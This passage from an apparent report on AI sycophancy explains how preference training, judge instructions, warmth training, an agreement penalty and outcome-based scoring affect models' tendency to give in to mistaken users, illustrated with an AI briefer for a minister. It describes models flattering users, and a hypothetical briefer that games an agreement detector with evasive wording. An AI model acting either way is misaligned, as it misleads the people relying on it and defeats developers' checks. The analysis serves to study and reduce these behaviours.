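A developer can train a model on preferences without asking anyone which answer they like. One method labels a large, capable model's answer "preferred" and a tiny model's answer to the same request "rejected", on the assumption that the larger model usually writes better answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines OLMo-3, which learned partly from 125,000 such pairs.

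The researchers tested its 7-billion-weight version on 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. They then raised one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook contradicted the answer. The model gave up 12 percent of its answers before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. The next stage of training rewarded answers that a computer could check, and the rate stayed about the same.

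This habit had no obvious source in the pairs. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of the about 260,000 pairs in the full set. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time.

This kind of training moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred writer's answers from the rejected writer's. The large Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one that wrote the rejected answers. The model in training picked up this tendency along with the better quality, even though hardly any of the answer pairs contained an objection.

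The researchers checked this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. They summarised each pair by the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in, which is zero if both give in equally often. It is about 3.1 for the two Qwen models, and −3.1 with their roles reversed. This number accounted for 76 percent of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. With the original labels, the trained model gave in 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

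The researchers removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, but the model still gave in about as often. Changing which models wrote the answers made a large difference. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models, training on those pairs produced less than half the original increase in how often the model gave in. The researchers recommend taking preferred and rejected answers from models that give in about equally often. They worked only with student models of 7 or 8 billion weights and with multiple-choice questions, so larger briefers may not learn in the same way.

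Their results also fit what Yao and colleagues saw in Tülu-3, since its original preference data slightly reduced the habit there too. When the researchers replaced the answers in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

Approval may still have an effect through the training of earlier models. The large Qwen model is an assistant, and some of its tendency to give in may come from its own preference training. Removing raters from a new model's training does not remove their influence on the older models that write its training data.

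### Judges with written instructions

Another option is to have a model judge the answers under written instructions. Shapira and colleagues see promise in feedback based on explicit rules, because it need not copy raters' biases. But in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier, a small model agreed more when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when they stressed the opposite values. The table also shows the result under a neutral judge. All the results come from messages written to provoke false agreement.

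| What the judge's instructions rewarded | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| The value, such as supportiveness | 39.88% |
| No particular value | 37.89% |
| The opposite of the value | 36.93% |

Supportiveness had the largest effect, with a difference of almost 6 points between rewarding it and rewarding its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness told the judge to favour answers that "validate" the user's views. Those for another value, user-centricity, favoured answers that treated users as the authority on their own situation. An agency could easily write similar instructions for a minister's AI briefer without intending flattery.

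However, changing the judge's instructions had little effect on how often the model agreed inappropriately. Compared with a neutral judge, instructions that stressed the values raised the rate by about 2 points, and instructions that rewarded their opposites lowered it by only about 1. Under every judge, the model agreed inappropriately with more than a third of the test messages. It had already gone through post-training before this experiment, so the remaining agreement may come from that earlier training.

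A developer can also make a model more sycophantic by training it to have a warm tone. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the interaction between warmth training and a user's stated belief multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.25. That effect alone would raise a 20 percent error rate to about 24 percent. A ministry that asks for a friendlier briefer may therefore get a less reliable one, even if it never rewards agreement.

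### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping approval in the training and cancelling its effect on agreement. Their reward formula multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(beta × reward), where beta is the strength of training. To stop this from making agreement with a false belief more common, they subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with one:

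penalty = (1 / beta) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of exp(beta × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training would make agreement rarer even without one.

A short calculation shows what the penalty does. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Without a penalty, training gives agreeing answers a total weight of p × M₁ and correcting answers (1 − p) × M₀. The penalty multiplies the first weight by M₀ / M₁, which turns it into p × M₀. The share of agreeing answers after training is then:

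p × M₀ / (p × M₀ + (1 − p) × M₀) = p

The model therefore ends with the same rate of agreement it started with. Suppose beta is 2, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correcting answer 0, as in the earlier example of the minister. M₁ is then e, or about 2.72, and M₀ is 1, so the penalty is 0.5. The table shows the result for three starting models.

| Agreement before reward training | After training without the penalty | After training with the penalty |
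|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 54% | 30% |
| 90% | 96% | 90% |

The penalty protects a model that starts out frank, but one that starts out agreeing 90 percent of the time will still do so afterwards. The starting model has usually already been trained on example answers, and Yao and colleagues found that Tülu-3 models gave in most often at that stage. Ordinary preference training reduced this habit, whereas the penalty would preserve it.

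In this example the penalty equals the average lead of the agreeing answers, but it can be larger. If half of the agreeing answers scored 1 and half scored 0, their average lead would still be 0.5, but the penalty would have to be about 0.72 because training most strongly favours the agreeing answers that score highest.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps the average rate from rising. Agreement can still rise on some topics. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30 percent of the time on both trivia and wars. Agreeing and correcting answers score the same on trivia, but agreeing answers score 1 point higher on wars. With beta at 2, a single penalty of about 0.6 keeps the overall rate at 30 percent, but agreement falls to about 11 percent on trivia and rises to about 49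 percent on wars.

The penalty also depends on a detector that can tell when an answer agrees with the user, and on knowing that the user is wrong. Developers can check the answer to a trivia question, but nobody may know yet whether a minister is wrong about an offensive. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. An AI briefer might learn to write that the offensive "faces challenges", which avoids agreeing with the minister without telling him that he is wrong.

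### Scoring an answer after the event

Hindsight feedback avoids the need to know the answer in advance. The rater, or an automatic score, judges an answer only after events have shown whether it was right. A briefer would have to state a probability, since nobody can score "faces challenges" against what happened. The developer would store the forecast, wait, and then calculate a penalty such as:

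penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the reports support a 25 percent chance that an offensive will succeed, but the minister is hopeful. An honest briefer says 25 percent and a flattering one says 75 percent. If the offensive fails, the honest briefer's penalty is 0.06 and the flatterer's is 0.56. If it succeeds, the penalties are reversed. Because failure is three times as likely as success, the honest briefer's average penalty is 0.19 and the flatterer's is 0.44.

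A single event is not enough to compare the two briefers, since the flatterer would come out ahead a quarter of the time. Over nine unrelated forecasts with the same odds, the honest briefer would be ahead about 95 percent of the time. A developer would therefore need many questions with known outcomes, and a small intelligence service may not produce enough of them on any one subject. It could use old files whose outcomes are known, provided the model had not read about those outcomes in its first phase of training.

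Warnings are also hard to score because leaders act on them. If a briefer says that an offensive will probably fail and the minister sends reinforcements, the offensive may succeed, and the briefer would then get a bad score for a useful forecast. A developer could ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of success without reinforcements, but if the minister sends them, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

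Scoring an AI briefer on outcomes, even with perfect hindsight, would not remove all its deference to ministers, and it shouldn't, because a minister's opinion is evidence too. It would move the briefer towards giving that opinion the weight it deserves. But if ministers were usually right in the training examples, the briefer could still agree too readily with one who was wrong.

### Models that disagree too much

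A model that never changes its answer would score very well on many tests of sycophancy. The 0.6 percent rate that followed the swapped labels came from such a test. The test included only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the researchers could not tell whether the trained model would also reject a valid correction. They got this rate by teaching the model to prefer a tiny model's answers, which no developer would want in a product.

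Suppose a briefer makes 100 factual statements, 80 of them right. Its reader objects to all 20 wrong statements and, mistakenly, to 20 of the right ones. A briefer that never changes its statements finishes with 80 right. One that always gives in corrects the 20 errors but makes 20 right statements wrong, so it also finishes with 80 right. A test that counts only right statements made wrong would give the first briefer a perfect score and the second a poor one.

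Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measure has a similar limit, since it counts inappropriate agreement but not needless opposition to a valid claim. That is reasonable for a measure of sycophancy, but an agency that chose a briefer by this measure alone might pick one that needlessly contradicts a well-informed minister. Claude Opus 5's reluctance to revise its answers for credible sources, described earlier, is a mild form of this problem.

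Firmness can also conflict with honest uncertainty. De Marez and colleagues found that a large lead for the right answer is what protects post-trained models from pressure. Some developers try to make models less overconfident, which should help a briefer whose readers need accurate probabilities. But this could also shrink the lead, so that a briefer trained to admit doubt would give way more easily to a confident minister. De Marez and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

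Yao and colleagues suggest looking for three properties instead of a low rate of changed answers. A model should keep a firmly held answer when the user objects without giving a reason, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and give up shaky answers more readily than firm ones. None of the 13 versions they tested had all three properties, but each property appeared in at least one version.
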